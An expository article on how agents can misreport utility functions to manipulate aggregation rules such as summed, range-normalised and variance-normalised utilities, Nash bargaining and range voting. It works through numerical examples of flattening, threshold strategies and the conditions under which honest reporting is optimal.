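# Strategic manipulation of utility functions in aggregation schemes

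## What does it mean to combine utility functions?

Suppose Ann and Bob each score three restaurants from 0 to 10 and go to the one with the highest total. Ann's honest scores are 10 for the Thai place and 8 for the Italian one. Bob prefers the Italian place by enough that it would win if both scored honestly. But Ann gives it a 0, so they go to the Thai place.

An aggregation rule takes everyone's utility functions, the numbers that record how each person values each outcome, and returns an outcome or a lottery over outcomes. Economists and philosophers use such rules to model voting, bargaining and fair compromise. An agent manipulates the rule strategically when it submits a utility function chosen for its effect on the result rather than its accuracy. Lederer (2025) points out in *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* that false reports make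 it hard to tell which outcomes people want, and that theorists usually prove a voting rule's good properties on the assumption that voters are honest. Manipulation also favours those who have the means to find out how everyone else will vote.

### Where the numbers come from

Ann ranks Thai above Italian and Italian above the burger bar. We can't tell from this ranking how close the Italian place comes to the Thai one, but we can tell from her choices between gambles. We assign 0 to the burger bar and 1 to the Thai place, then offer Ann either the Italian place for certain or a coin toss between the other two. If she is indifferent, the Italian place gets 1/2. If she prefers the Italian place, its number is higher, and we can raise the chance of Thai in the gamble until she is indifferent. For Ann this happens at an 80 per cent chance, so the Italian place gets 0.8.

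*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) builds a whole utility function this way. It shows that the value of any gamble then equals its expected utility, which is the sum of the outcomes' numbers, each multiplied by its probability. The method works for any agent that satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory. Such an agent can compare any two gambles and has no circular preferences. Mixing the same third prospect into both gambles does not reverse its preference, and a small enough probability can offset any outcome, however good or bad.

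The endpoints 0 and 1 were arbitrary. As Nash (1950) notes in *The Bargaining Problem*, if U represents an agent's preferences, then so does aU + b for any positive a and any b. Since probabilities sum to 1, the expected value of a gamble under aU + b is a times its expected value under U, plus b, and the gambles stay in the same order because a is positive. Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in the same way. Ann's preferences are equally well represented by 1, 0.8, 0, by 10, 8, 0 and by −30, −32, −40. In all three, the step from Italian up to Thai is a quarter of the step from burgers up to Italian. Her choices determine that proportion but not the size of the numbers.

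### Why a plain sum fails

Trouble starts when a second person's numbers come in. Suppose Bob's honest scores are 5 for Thai, 10 for Italian and 0 for burgers.

| | Thai | Italian | Burgers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Bob | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Sum | 15 | 18 | 0 |
| Sum if Ann multiplies her numbers by 10 | 105 | 90 | 0 |

Ann's larger numbers represent the same preferences as her smaller ones, but they change the decision. Bob can change it back by multiplying his numbers by ten as well. If Ann multiplies by a and Bob by b, the Thai place wins whenever 2a is greater than 5b, so the decision depends on two multipliers that have nothing to do with what either of them wants. Adding a constant has no effect here, because a thousand extra points from Ann for every restaurant raises all the totals equally. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008), the economist John Harsanyi explains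 that people's utilities cannot meaningfully be added together unless they share a unit, and that deciding whether they do already involves comparing one person's gains with another's.

### Harsanyi's theorem

*Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Harsanyi, 1955) proved a theorem that makes sums hard to avoid when combining utility functions. In its usual modern form, the theorem has two conditions. The group's preferences over gambles must satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, as each member's do. The group must also respect unanimity: if every member finds one gamble at least as good as another, so does the group, and if some member also strictly prefers it, the group does too. A group that meets both conditions chooses as if it were maximising a weighted sum of its members' utility functions, with every weight positive.

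Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain why with two coin tosses. Suppose that Ann and Bob can have separate meals, and set the value of the worst meal at 0 for each of them and for the group. In the first toss, heads gives both a good meal and tails gives both the worst. In the second, heads gives only Ann a good meal and tails gives only Bob one. Ann and Bob each have an even chance of a good meal in either toss, so the group must be indifferent between the tosses. The group's value for both good meals together therefore equals its value for Ann's alone plus its value for Bob's alone. When Bob's meal is fixed, the group must rank gambles as Ann does, so its value for her meal is a fixed multiple of her utility. The same holds for Bob, so the group's utility is a weighted sum of theirs. This proof assumes that one can change Ann's outcome without changing Bob's. Other proofs don't need this assumption,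 but their algebra is harder and the weights may not be unique.

The unanimity condition affects the sign of the weights, and Pivato sets out the variants in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*. Harsanyi's 1955 condition requires only that the group be indifferent whenever all its members are. Under this condition, some weights can be negative, so the group may count a member's loss as a gain.

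Harsanyi's theorem does not determine how large the weights should be. With weights of 1 and 1, Ann and Bob go to the Italian place. With weights of 3 for Ann and 1 for Bob, they go to the Thai place, by 35 to 34. Both choices satisfy every condition. Brandl (2020) observes in *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* that requiring equal weights does not help. Somebody must still choose which of Ann's many equivalent utility functions gets the weight of 1, and a version with ten times the spread has ten times the influence.

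Scholars have long disputed what the sum measures. Amartya Sen objected that Harsanyi had found little more than a way to write down group preferences, because utilities derived from choices between gambles need not measure anyone's welfare. In *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) answer Sen with extra assumptions that tie the sum to classical utilitarianism, though they too end with a sum whose weights need not be equal. The dispute matters less for strategic manipulation, because an agent that knows a rule will add up the reports has a reason to distort its own, whatever the utilities measure.

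Harsanyi's more important assumption is that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Brandl recounts Mongin's 1995 proof that when members hold different beliefs, the full unanimity condition forces the group to adopt all of one member's preferences.

### Normalising and adding

Most proposals for filling the gap either put all the utility functions on a common scale and add them, or treat the decision as a bargain.

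Putting a utility function on a common scale, or normalising it, means choosing one representative from all the versions aU + b. Range normalisation chooses the version whose worst outcome scores 0 and whose best scores 1:

range-normalised U(x) = (U(x) − min U) / (max U − min U)

Ann's utilities come out as 1, 0.8 and 0, whatever multiplier she uses. Bob's come out as 0.5, 1 and 0, so the Italian place wins by 1.8 to 1.5. Economists call this rule relative utilitarianism, and Dhillon and Mertens derived it from a set of axioms in 1999. As Brandl spells out, the rule assumes that the gap in utility between the best and worst options is equally large for everyone.

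Variance normalisation looks at how an agent's values spread over all the outcomes, and not only at the two extremes. It needs a probability p(x) for each outcome. With μ for the agent's average utility under those probabilities and σ for the standard deviation, the formula is

variance-normalised U(x) = (U(x) − μ) / σ, where μ = Σ p(x)U(x) and σ² = Σ p(x)(U(x) − μ)²

If each restaurant has probability 1/3, σ is about 4.32 for Ann and 4.08 for Bob, and the totals are 0.93 for Thai, 1.69 for Italian and −2.61 for burgers. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord make the main case for this method in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. Their paper is chiefly about how one person should weigh rival moral theories, a problem with the same mathematical form. They argue that equal variance comes closest to giving each party an "equal say". They also quote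 Sen's objection to the 0-to-1 scale, that other scales look just as even-handed, such as one that gives the worst outcome 0 and makes each person's scores sum to 1.

The results of both methods depend on which outcomes are included. If we remove the burger bar, which neither Ann nor Bob wants, range normalisation gives Ann utilities of 1 and 0 and Bob utilities of 0 and 1. The Italian place, which won before, is now tied. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord prefer to normalise across all the choices an agent might face rather than only the current options, partly because the latter can produce cycles, with A chosen over B, B over C and C over A.

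### Bargaining from a disagreement point

Nash took another route in 1950. He asked what two parties should agree on when either can refuse, and started from the disagreement point, d, which is what each party gets if they strike no bargain. The Nash bargaining solution is the outcome x, or the gamble over outcomes, that maximises the product of the two gains:

(U₁(x) − U₁(d)) × (U₂(x) − U₂(d))

Subtracting each party's utility without an agreement cancels any constant added to its utility function. Multiplying a utility function by a positive number scales every product of the parties' gains by the same factor, so the best outcome doesn't change. The parties therefore need no common scale. Nash showed that maximizing this product is the only rule that allows such rescaling and also meets three further conditions: the parties never settle for an outcome when another would be better for both,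 they gain equally if their positions are symmetrical, and their agreement stays the same if some options they would not have chosen disappear.

In his own example, Bill and Jack barter their belongings. Bill trades a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife, so Bill gains 12 on his scale and Jack gains 5 on his. If Jack multiplies all his numbers by ten, maximizing the product of their gains still selects this swap. Maximizing the sum would instead give Jack all five of Bill's goods and give Bill at most a pen in return.

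The disagreement point, however, matters a great deal. If Ann and Bob end up at the burger bar whenever they fail to agree, Italian has the larger product, 80 against 50 for Thai. But if Ann has leftovers at home that she rates at 7, while Bob still gets 0 without an agreement, Thai beats Italian by 15 to 10. A gamble with a three-in-four chance of Thai and a one-in-four chance of Italian does slightly better than either, at about 15.6.

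Nash assumed that each bargainer has "full knowledge of the tastes and preferences of the other". Without that assumption, the solution has to be based on what the bargainers report.

### When is a rule strategyproof?

An aggregation rule is strategyproof if no agent can ever do better by misreporting, that is, by submitting a utility function other than its own. Write f(u, r) for the lottery that the rule returns when an agent reports u and the others report r. The rule is strategyproof if, for every agent, every true utility function u, every false report v and every combination r of the others' reports,

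expected value of u under f(u, r) ≥ expected value of u under f(v, r)

The true u appears on both sides because an agent who reports v still values the result according to u. *Partial Strategyproofness* (2014) has the same inequality for rules under which agents report only a ranking.

Under this strict standard, one profitable lie in one possible situation disqualifies a rule, even if the liar could never have known enough to find it. Ann's false 0 therefore disqualifies adding up scores. Random dictatorship, which draws one person by lot and takes that person's favourite outcome, passes because Ann's report counts only if she is drawn, and then the truth gets her what she most wants. Few attractive rules pass, for reasons that Gibbard and Satterthwaite made precise in impossibility theorems in the 1970s.

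### Scale, shape and real change

Discussions of manipulation often run together three things that Ann might do to get her Thai dinner.

She might exaggerate the scale and write 100, 80, 0. This works against a plain sum but not against the other methods in this section. Either normalisation cancels the multiplier, and the multiplier doesn't change which option has the highest Nash product.

Ann might instead change the shape of her utility function and write 10, 0, 0, as she did at the start. Range normalisation turns this into 1, 0, 0, and the Thai place wins by 1.5 to 1. No choice of a and b will turn 1, 0, 0 back into 1, 0.8, 0, so no method that only shifts and stretches can recover her true utilities. Somebody who loves Thai food and sees no difference between Italian and burgers would honestly report the same numbers, and no rule that sees only the numbers can treat Ann and that person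 differently. Giving the same score to outcomes one values differently is called flattening, and under range normalisation it can greatly benefit the person who does it.

Ann might instead change her preferences themselves, which is called self-modification. If she manages to put herself off Italian food, 10, 0, 0 becomes her true utility function, and even a perfect lie detector would detect no lie. This makes it harder to say whether she has gained. By her old utility function she has, since she gets the Thai place at 10 instead of the Italian at 8. But if Bob gets his way on another evening and they go to the Italian place, she will enjoy it no more than a burger, though she used to rate it at 8.

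## How can an agent gain by flattening or clipping its utility function?

Range normalisation fixes only the two ends of an agent's scale. The agent can put everything else wherever it likes in between.

Suppose two agents choose among four outcomes by range-normalising their utility functions and adding them. A is agent 1's favourite and B is agent 2's. M is a compromise that both like a lot, and D is an outcome that neither wants.

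| | A | M | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Agent 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Sum if agent 1 reports 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0 |

If both agents are honest, M wins and each gets 0.8. If only agent 1 lies, reporting 1 for A and 0 for the other three options, A wins with a total of 1.2 to B's 1.0. Agent 1 then gets 1, and agent 2 drops from 0.8 to 0.2. Agent 1 was already giving A the maximum, so the lie works only by lowering the other options' totals.

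Agent 1 has flattened M, B and D into a single score. It could have produced the same report by clipping, replacing every value beyond some bound with the bound itself. If agent 1 raises every utility below 0.8 to 0.8, its utilities become 1, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8. Range normalisation then stretches the remaining gap over the whole scale, giving 1, 0, 0, 0.

A milder distortion would also make A win, since any lower bound above 2/3 is enough. With a bound of 0.7, the report is 1, 0.33, 0, 0, and A beats M by 1.2 to 1.13. Agent 1 can also make A win without giving any two outcomes the same score. The report 1, 0.3, 0.1, 0 keeps all four outcomes in their true order and would not look odd to someone checking for cheating, but A still wins by 1.2 to 1.1.

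The same manipulation works when there are many outcomes. Suppose an agent's utility function has a tall hump over the outcomes it loves and a low hump over others it finds barely acceptable. The low hump makes the group more likely to choose one of the barely acceptable outcomes. If the agent removes that hump from its reported utility function, the group's total utility for those outcomes falls, and the choice may move to the tall hump instead. The effect would be different under variance normalisation, because pushing scores to the extremes raises the variance. If the group could detect false reports, the agent would have the same incentive to actually stop valuing its second-best outcomes.

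### If both agents flatten

Agent 2 can do the same and report 0, 0, 1, 0. If both agents misreport, A and B tie on 1 and M gets 0. A coin toss between A and B is worth 0.6 to each agent, less than the 0.8 each would get if both were honest. If each agent can choose only between reporting honestly and misreporting in this way, the payoffs are as follows, with agent 1's first.

| | Agent 2 honest | Agent 2 flattens |
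|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 honest | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.2, 1 |
| Agent 1 flattens | 1, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if neither does. By flattening, Agent 1 gets 1 instead of 0.8 if its partner is honest, and 0.6 instead of 0.2 if its partner also flattens.

The game stops being a prisoner's dilemma once the agents may report any utilities they like. If agent 2 reports 0, 0, 1, 0, agent 1 does better by reporting 1, 1, 0, 0 than 1, 0, 0, 0, because A, M and B then tie on 1 and a random draw among them is worth 0.67 to agent 1. Agent 2 can then do better by reporting 0, 1, 1, 0. M wins with a total of 2, and both agents are back at 0.8.

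This pair of reports is a Nash equilibrium because neither agent can gain by changing its own report. The only outcome that agent 1 prefers to M is A. But agent 2 gives 0 to A and 1 to both M and B, so A's total can't exceed 1 and the totals for M and B can't fall below 1. The best agent 1 can do for A is force a three-way tie, which is again worth only 0.67. The same argument applies to agent 2 and B.

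Both agents are lying in this equilibrium. Agent 1 reports that it likes the compromise, M, as much as its favourite and dislikes B as much as the dud. They still get the outcome that honest reports would have given them, because both report a utility of 1 for M. They lost that outcome earlier by reporting 0 for M.

### Where to put the threshold

Whether an outcome should get a 1 or a 0 depends on how the agent's scores affect the chances of winning. The simplest assumption is that each outcome's chance rises in a straight line with the score that the agent gives it. The chances must still sum to 1, so whatever one outcome gains the others lose. Write v(x) for the reported score of outcome x, v̄ for the average reported score, and p₀(x) for the chance that x wins if the agent scores everything equally. Then, for some positive k,

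p(x) = p₀(x) + k(v(x) − v̄)

The agent's expected utility is Σ p(x)u(x), where u is its true utility function. The p₀ part doesn't depend on the report. If ū is the agent's average true utility over the outcomes, the rest comes to

k Σ (v(x) − v̄)u(x) = k Σ v(x)(u(x) − ū)

The two sides are equal because Σ v̄u(x) and Σ v(x)ū both equal the number of outcomes times v̄ū. On the right-hand side, each score v(x) is multiplied by a fixed number, u(x) − ū. The agent wants v(x) as high as possible where this number is positive and as low as possible where it is negative. With scores between 0 and 1, the agent therefore reports 1 for every outcome whose utility is above its average and 0 for every outcome whose utility is below it.

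Agent 1's average is 0.5, so the multipliers for A, M, B and D are 0.5, 0.3, −0.3 and −0.5. The best report is (1, 1, 0, 0), with a sum of 0.8, compared with 0.68 for the honest report. The report (1, 0, 0, 0), which worked so well against an honest agent 2, has a sum of only 0.5. So an agent that knows nothing about the others does worse by flattening everything except its favourite than by reporting honestly. If both agents follow the threshold rule, they reach the equilibrium in which M wins.

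In most elections some candidates are likelier to win than others. Theorists have worked out what to do about this for range voting, in which voters score each candidate on a fixed scale and the highest total wins. It is nearly the same as range normalisation followed by addition, except that a voter may leave the ends of the scale unused. The mathematician Warren Smith (2009), in *Range voting optimal strategy theorem*, gives a short proof of where the threshold should go. A voter's score for candidate C matters only if C is close to a tie for the lead with some other candidate X. If C then wins instead of X, the voter gains U(C) − U(X), which may be negative. Smith takes the chance of such a tie to be proportional to P(C)P(X), where P is each candidate's chance of winning. Raising C's score is then worth an amount proportional to

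P(C) × Σ P(X)(U(C) − U(X))

This is positive whenever U(C) is greater than Σ P(X)U(X), the voter's expected utility from the election. So the voter should give full marks to every candidate better than that expectation and zero to the others. If all the candidates are equally likely to win, the threshold is again the plain average. Smith credits the theorem to Hoffman, Merrill, and Brams and Fishburn, who proved it in the late 1970s and early 1980s for approval voting, where voters can give each candidate only a 0 or a 1.

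The threshold now depends on what voters believe, and so does whether a compromise wins. Suppose that agents 1 and 2 are two equally large camps of voters. If everyone thinks that A and B have roughly even chances and the compromise M has a slim one, the threshold in both camps is about 0.6. Everyone gives M the maximum score, and it wins easily. But if each camp is 90 per cent sure that its own favourite will win, the threshold rises to about 0.92. Everyone then gives M a 0, and A and B tie.

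The blog post *range voting harmful* (2024) derives all-or-nothing scores without using the sizes of the utilities. The voter minimises expected regret, where regret is the total distance between the scores they gave the two leading candidates and the ideal scores, which are 1 for the better of the two and 0 for the other. Expected regret is linear in each score, so the best score is again at one end of the scale. A candidate gets a 1 if they are more likely to be the better of the top two than the worse. This rule and Smith's can produce different scores. If a voter values four candidates at 1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0 and every pair is equally likely to lead, the regret rule gives a 1 to the best two, while Smith's rule gives a 1 only to the favourite because its threshold is 0.375.

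All these results depend on averaging. If influence is linear, a score of 0.5 is worth the average of a 0 and a 1 to the voter, so it can't beat the better of the two. *Preference Intensity Representation* proves a general version of this for rules that add up points. It calls a ballot extremal if it favours some candidate over another and is not a mixture of other ballots. Two rules with the same extremal ballots, apart from a change of scale, are strategically equivalent in large elections. In such elections, a scale of 0 to 100 therefore gives strategic voters no advantage over a choice of 0 or 1, and range voting is strategically equivalent to approval voting.

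Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, expected the same when utilities are range-normalised and then added. They thought voters, except perhaps in very small groups, would see that only 0s and 1s gave their votes full effect.

### How much does the agent need to know?

Smith (2005), in *Strategy in Range Voting and COAF voting systems*, points out that a voter who knows everyone else's scores need only work out the best candidate they can get elected, then give that candidate and any better ones the maximum score and everyone else the minimum. Agent 1 did this at the start, knowing that agent 2 would report 0.2, 0.8, 1, 0 and that A could win.

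A wrong guess can leave agent 1 worse off than honesty would. Suppose agent 2 actually reports 0, 0.9, 1, 0. If agent 1 reports honestly, M wins with a total of 1.7 and agent 1 gets 0.8. If it reports 1, 0, 0, 0 instead, A and B tie and it gets 0.6.

*It's Not All Black and White* (2025) studies how much an agent must know to lie without risk under rules that divide goods among agents. One such rule rescales each agent's values so that they add up to a fixed total, then gives each good to whoever values it most on the new scale. A manipulation is safe if, given what the agent knows, it can never leave the agent worse off and sometimes leaves it better off. An agent that knows none of the others' reports has no safe manipulation. To claim more for one good, it must claim less for another, so it might lose the second good when it would have won the first anyway.

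With three or more goods, knowing one other agent's report can be enough to remove the risk. Suppose an agent's true values are 50, 30 and 20, and it knows that a rival will report 30, 35 and 35. If it reports truthfully, it will lose the last two goods whatever anyone else does. It therefore gives up nothing by reporting 100, 0 and 0, which will win it the first good even against a third agent who values that good at 60.

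### When a middling score is best

The argument for all-or-nothing scores assumes that half a point has half the effect of a whole point. Smith's 2005 paper gives two conditions, either of which makes this close enough to true in a large election. The first is that each candidate is far more likely to win than the next most likely one. The second is that three-way near-ties are negligibly rare and a voter's chance of breaking a tie between two candidates is proportional to the difference between the scores the voter gives them.

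In a small group, neither may hold. In Smith's simplest example, you value candidates A, B and C at 10, 5 and 0. You know the other voters' totals are either (1, 1.1, 1) or (0, 1.1, 1.2), but you don't know which.

| Your vote for A, B, C | If the others' totals are 1, 1.1, 1 | If the others' totals are 0, 1.1, 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | A wins | C wins |
| 1, 1, 0 | B wins | B wins |
| 1, 0.5, 0 | A wins | B wins |

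Giving B half a point is enough for B to beat C when A cannot win, but not enough for B to beat A when A can. If the two cases are equally likely, this vote gives you an average utility of 7.5, while the other two votes give you 5. It is also your honest vote, since you value B exactly halfway between A and C.

The best strategy isn't usually honest like this. Smith also simulated two small elections, 25 million times each. The first has three voters: you, somebody whose scores you know, and somebody who scores at random. The second adds another random voter. You give your favourite a 1 and your least favourite a 0, and must choose a score for the middle candidate, whom you value at about 0.83 in the smaller election and 0.94 in the larger.

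| Score for the middle candidate | Your expected utility, three voters | Your expected utility, four voters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8354 | 0.9435 |
| Honest (0.83 or 0.94) | 0.8436 | 0.9441 |
| Best found (0.58 or 0.46) | 0.8512 | 0.9478 |
| 0 | 0.8359 | 0.9409 |

The honest score beats both exaggerations, but an agent can do better by giving a slightly lower score than the honest one. Even with the best score, the agent gains less than 0.01 over honesty, on a scale where the best and worst candidates differ by 1.

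Lomax and Smith's *Personal Utility vs Strategy Analysis of "Range-2" three-candidate election* illustrates how special the circumstances must be for a middle score to be a voter's best choice. Voters score three candidates 0, 1 or 2, and the voter in question values the best candidate at 20 and the worst at 0. The paper lists the 40 patterns of other people's votes in which this voter's ballot could make a difference, 15 with two candidates in contention and 25 with all three. If three-way contests never occur, giving the middle candidate a 1 is never better than both a 0 and a 2. If all 40 patterns are equally likely, the paper's totals imply that a 1 is best only when the voter values the middle candidate at between about 14.5 and 15.4. A 0 is best below that range, and a 2 is best above it.

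Voters can also have reason to give middling scores when everybody is being strategic. *Preference Intensity Representation* has an example in which seven voters again score candidates, here X, Y and Z, at 0, 1 or 2. Three voters give X 2 points each. Two others value Y at 6, Z at 1 and X at 0. The last two want Z and give it 2 points each, and one of them also gives Y 0, 1 or 2 points at random. If Y's supporters each give Y 2 points and Z 1, X and Z tie on 6, and Y sometimes joins them. If one of these supporters gave Z 0 instead, X would usually win, and if one gave Z 2, Z would win. Either change would cut that supporter's expected utility from 1.11 to 1. None of the seven can do better by voting differently.

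### Scoring a worse outcome above a better one

In the examples so far, no agent has had a reason to score a worse outcome above a better one. Smith shows that in range voting, giving your favourite candidate less than the maximum score never helps, because an extra point for the favourite can change the winner only to the favourite. By the same reasoning, your least favourite should get 0. With three candidates, the remaining one can't then be scored above the favourite or below the least favourite. With four, scoring the worse of the middle two above the better can be the best strategy.

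In an example that Smith traces to Brams, two liberals and two conservatives are running. You prefer either liberal to either conservative, and you have a slight preference within each pair. You expect the two liberals to finish almost level and the two conservatives likewise, but you don't know which pair will be ahead. Your vote could therefore almost certainly only decide which member of a pair wins. So you should give 1 to the better liberal and the better conservative and 0 to the other two, although this puts a conservative above a liberal. According to *Examples in which best Range Voting strategy is "dishonest" approval-style*, this vote is about twice as useful to you as a more obvious one, such as giving 1 to everyone except the worse conservative, because it is about twice as likely to swing the election.

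Misordering can benefit a voter even when the candidates' chances of winning aren't linked. Suppose the polls put A on 100, B on 80, C on 70 and D on 10, and you value A at 0, B at 20, D at 25 and C at some enormous number. You give B a 1 because the most likely close race is between A and B, and you give C a 1 because C is your favourite. D can come close to winning only if the polls are badly wrong, in which case C might well win too, and you would much rather C won. So you give D a 0, even though you prefer D to B.

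The same page estimates how often this happens using simulated voters with random utilities. Each voter considers the candidates in order, from the most likely winner to the least likely. The voter gives 1 to the better of the two front-runners and 0 to the other, then compares each further candidate with the average utility of those before. About 3 per cent of voters misorder at least one candidate when there are four candidates, 30 per cent when there are ten and 92 per cent when there are a hundred. In simulated elections with four or five candidates, the full strategy changed expected utility by only about one part in a thousand compared with simple threshold voting, so for most purposes an agent can ignore the refinements and flatten at the threshold.

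### What happens to the group

When everybody flattens their scores to 0 or 1, the totals no longer reflect how strongly voters prefer one candidate to another. Suppose 60 voters value X at 1, Y at 0.9 and Z at 0, while 40 voters value Y at 1, Z at 0.2 and X at 0. With honest scores, Y beats X by 94 to 60. But if everyone thinks Z has no chance, the 60 set their threshold for full marks between Y and X and give Y nothing. X then wins by 60 to 40, which gains each majority voter 0.1 and loses each minority voter 1. If all three candidates had seemed equally likely to win, the majority's threshold would have been about 0.63, so everybody would have given Y full marks and Y would still have won.

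Strategic reports can also lead to a respectable outcome when agents divide goods. In *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism*, Sobel studies agents who divide several commodities by maximising the sum of their range-normalised reported utilities. They may report any utility function that is increasing and concave, which rules out a sudden jump from 0 to 1. Sobel proves that the game has equilibria in which the agents receive what they would have bought, given their true utilities, in a certain kind of competitive market with equal incomes. Under further conditions, these are the only equilibrium outcomes in which nobody randomises.

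Agents who stay honest while others flatten are worse off. Under linear influence, agent 1's honest report had 15 per cent less effect than its best one. *range voting harmful* argues that this problem is worse under range voting than under other systems, because the winning strategy is so easy to spot. When strategic voting takes effort, many people will vote honestly because it is easier. Under range voting, it may be easier to give high scores to the candidates one likes and low scores to the rest than to work out an honest 0.7. The post makes an exception for groups such as some academic programme committees and grant panels, whose members may all want whatever is best by everyone's standards. They have no reason to exaggerate, and their middling scores give the group information that a 0 or a 1 would not.

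## Can a different way of scaling utilities remove the incentive?

Variance normalisation penalises the all-or-nothing scores that range normalisation rewards. If agent 1 reports 1, 1, 0, 0 instead of its true 1, 0.8, 0.2, 0, the standard deviation of its scores rises from 0.41 to 0.5. Variance normalisation divides by the standard deviation, so each point of difference in the false report counts for about 18 per cent less than in the true one.

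Range normalisation also gives a great deal of influence to agents who honestly rate every option as either very good or very bad. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* gives an example with moral theories in place of agents. Sophie is 99 per cent confident in a utilitarian theory whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She gives 1 per cent to a strict theory that sorts acts into permitted and forbidden, and forbids all lying. A murderer comes to her door, and she could save her family with a lie. Range normalisation makes that lie as bad under the strict theory as ten billion lives of agony are under the utilitarian one, so Sophie must tell the truth. Variance normalisation shrinks the strict theory's scale, because nearly all its scores are at one extreme or the other.

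### Why an uninformed agent should be honest

Smith's threshold theorem for range voting assumed that the chance of a close race between two outcomes is proportional to the product of their chances of winning, P(x)P(y). Suppose an agent's chance of swinging such a race is also proportional to the difference between its normalised scores for the two outcomes. An agent with true utilities u that reports v then has an expected gain proportional to

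Σ P(x)P(y)(v(x) − v(y))(u(x) − u(y)), summed over all pairs of outcomes.

Multiplying this out gives the covariance of the report and the true utilities,

Σ P(x)(v(x) − v̄)(u(x) − ū),

where v̄ and ū are averages under P. If all outcomes are equally likely, this is the linear-influence formula that led to all-or-nothing scores, apart from a constant.

Now suppose the rule scales every report to a variance of 1, using the same probabilities P. Let v* be the report with its average subtracted, and let u* be (u − ū)/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the true utilities. Both v* and u* have a variance of 1, and the agent's gain is σ times Σ P(x)v*(x)u*(x). Since a square can't be negative,

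0 ≤ Σ P(x)(v*(x) − u*(x))² = 2 − 2 Σ P(x)v*(x)u*(x).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the last sum is at most 1, and it equals 1 only if v* and u* are the same. The agent's best report is therefore its true utility function.

For agent 1, with four equally likely outcomes, the gains compare as follows. Honesty counts as 100 in each column.

| Report for A, M, B, D | Range normalisation | Variance normalisation |
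|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.8, 0.2, 0 (honest) | 100 | 100 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 118 | 97 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 74 | 70 |

The honesty result comes from Owen Cotton-Barratt's 2013 manuscript *Geometric reasons for normalising variance to aggregate preferences*. It assumes that agents agree on the probabilities of the outcomes and don't know one another's utilities. Stuart Armstrong, who worked with Cotton-Barratt on the problem, stresses the second condition in *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, though he admits that he did not fully understand the result. In the derivation above, both conditions ensure that the agent judges its influence by the same probabilities that the rule uses to compute variance.

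MacAskill (2014), in *Normative Uncertainty*, takes two other results from the manuscript, neither of which concerns honesty. The first is that only variance normalisation makes taking part worth the same to everybody. By the formula, an honest agent's gain is proportional to σ, so every agent gains the same amount on its own normalised scale. The second treats utility functions as points in space and measures how far each lies from total indifference. Equal Euclidean distance means equal variance. But if distance is the largest gap in any one coordinate, the same argument supports range normalisation, and MacAskill concedes that he has no decisive reason to prefer Euclidean distance to some of its rivals.

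Voters' ignorance of each other's values can also remove the incentive to lie under other rules. Kim (2013), in *Ordinal versus Cardinal Voting Rules*, considers voters whose values are private and independent, choosing among alternatives that all look alike beforehand. Kim designs a rule that uses strength of preference and produces more total utility than any rule based on rankings alone. Under this rule, voters gain nothing on average by lying.

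### What an informed agent can do

Agents usually know something about each other. If agent 1 knows that agent 2 will honestly report 0.2, 0.8, 1, 0, the earlier lie still works. When both report honestly, the compromise M wins under variance normalisation, with 1.46 against 0.49 for both A and B. If agent 1 instead reports 1, 0, 0, 0, A wins with 1.00, against 0.64 for B and 0.15 for M. Normalisation slightly penalises the extra variance in agent 1's report, but agent 1 still gets its favourite.

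Agents can also cheat without penalty. Suppose two agents must settle three yes/no issues and disagree about all of them. Agent 1 values winning them at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and agent 2 at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. An agent's utility is the sum of its values for the issues it wins. The rule normalises both utility functions and adds them, so each issue goes to the agent with the larger normalised weight.

Each agent's utility already runs from 0, if it loses every decision, to 1, if it wins them all, so range normalisation does not change the weights. For variance normalisation, we assume that all eight combinations of decisions are equally likely. The standard deviation of an agent's utility is then half the square root of the sum of its squared weights, which is 0.308 for agent 1 and 0.3 for agent 2.

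| | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range: agent 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Range: agent 1, honest | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Range: agent 1, false | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Variance: agent 2 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Variance: agent 1, honest | 1.62 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| Variance: agent 1, false | 0.97 | 1.62 | 0.65 |

If both agents report honestly, agent 1 wins only the first issue under either method, so it gets 0.5 and agent 2 gets 0.8. But agent 1 has far more weight on the first issue than it needs to win it. If it swaps its reported weights for the first two issues, it wins both and gets 0.8, while agent 2 drops to 0.4. The false report has the same three numbers as the true one in a different order, so its range and variance are the same.

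Agent 2 can respond by reporting 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, which wins back the second issue under either method, and agent 1 can then outbid it again. Both agents want the second issue as part of their best pair, and either can always beat the other on any two issues if the other has put some weight on the third. So for any pair of fixed reports, at least one agent can gain by changing its report.

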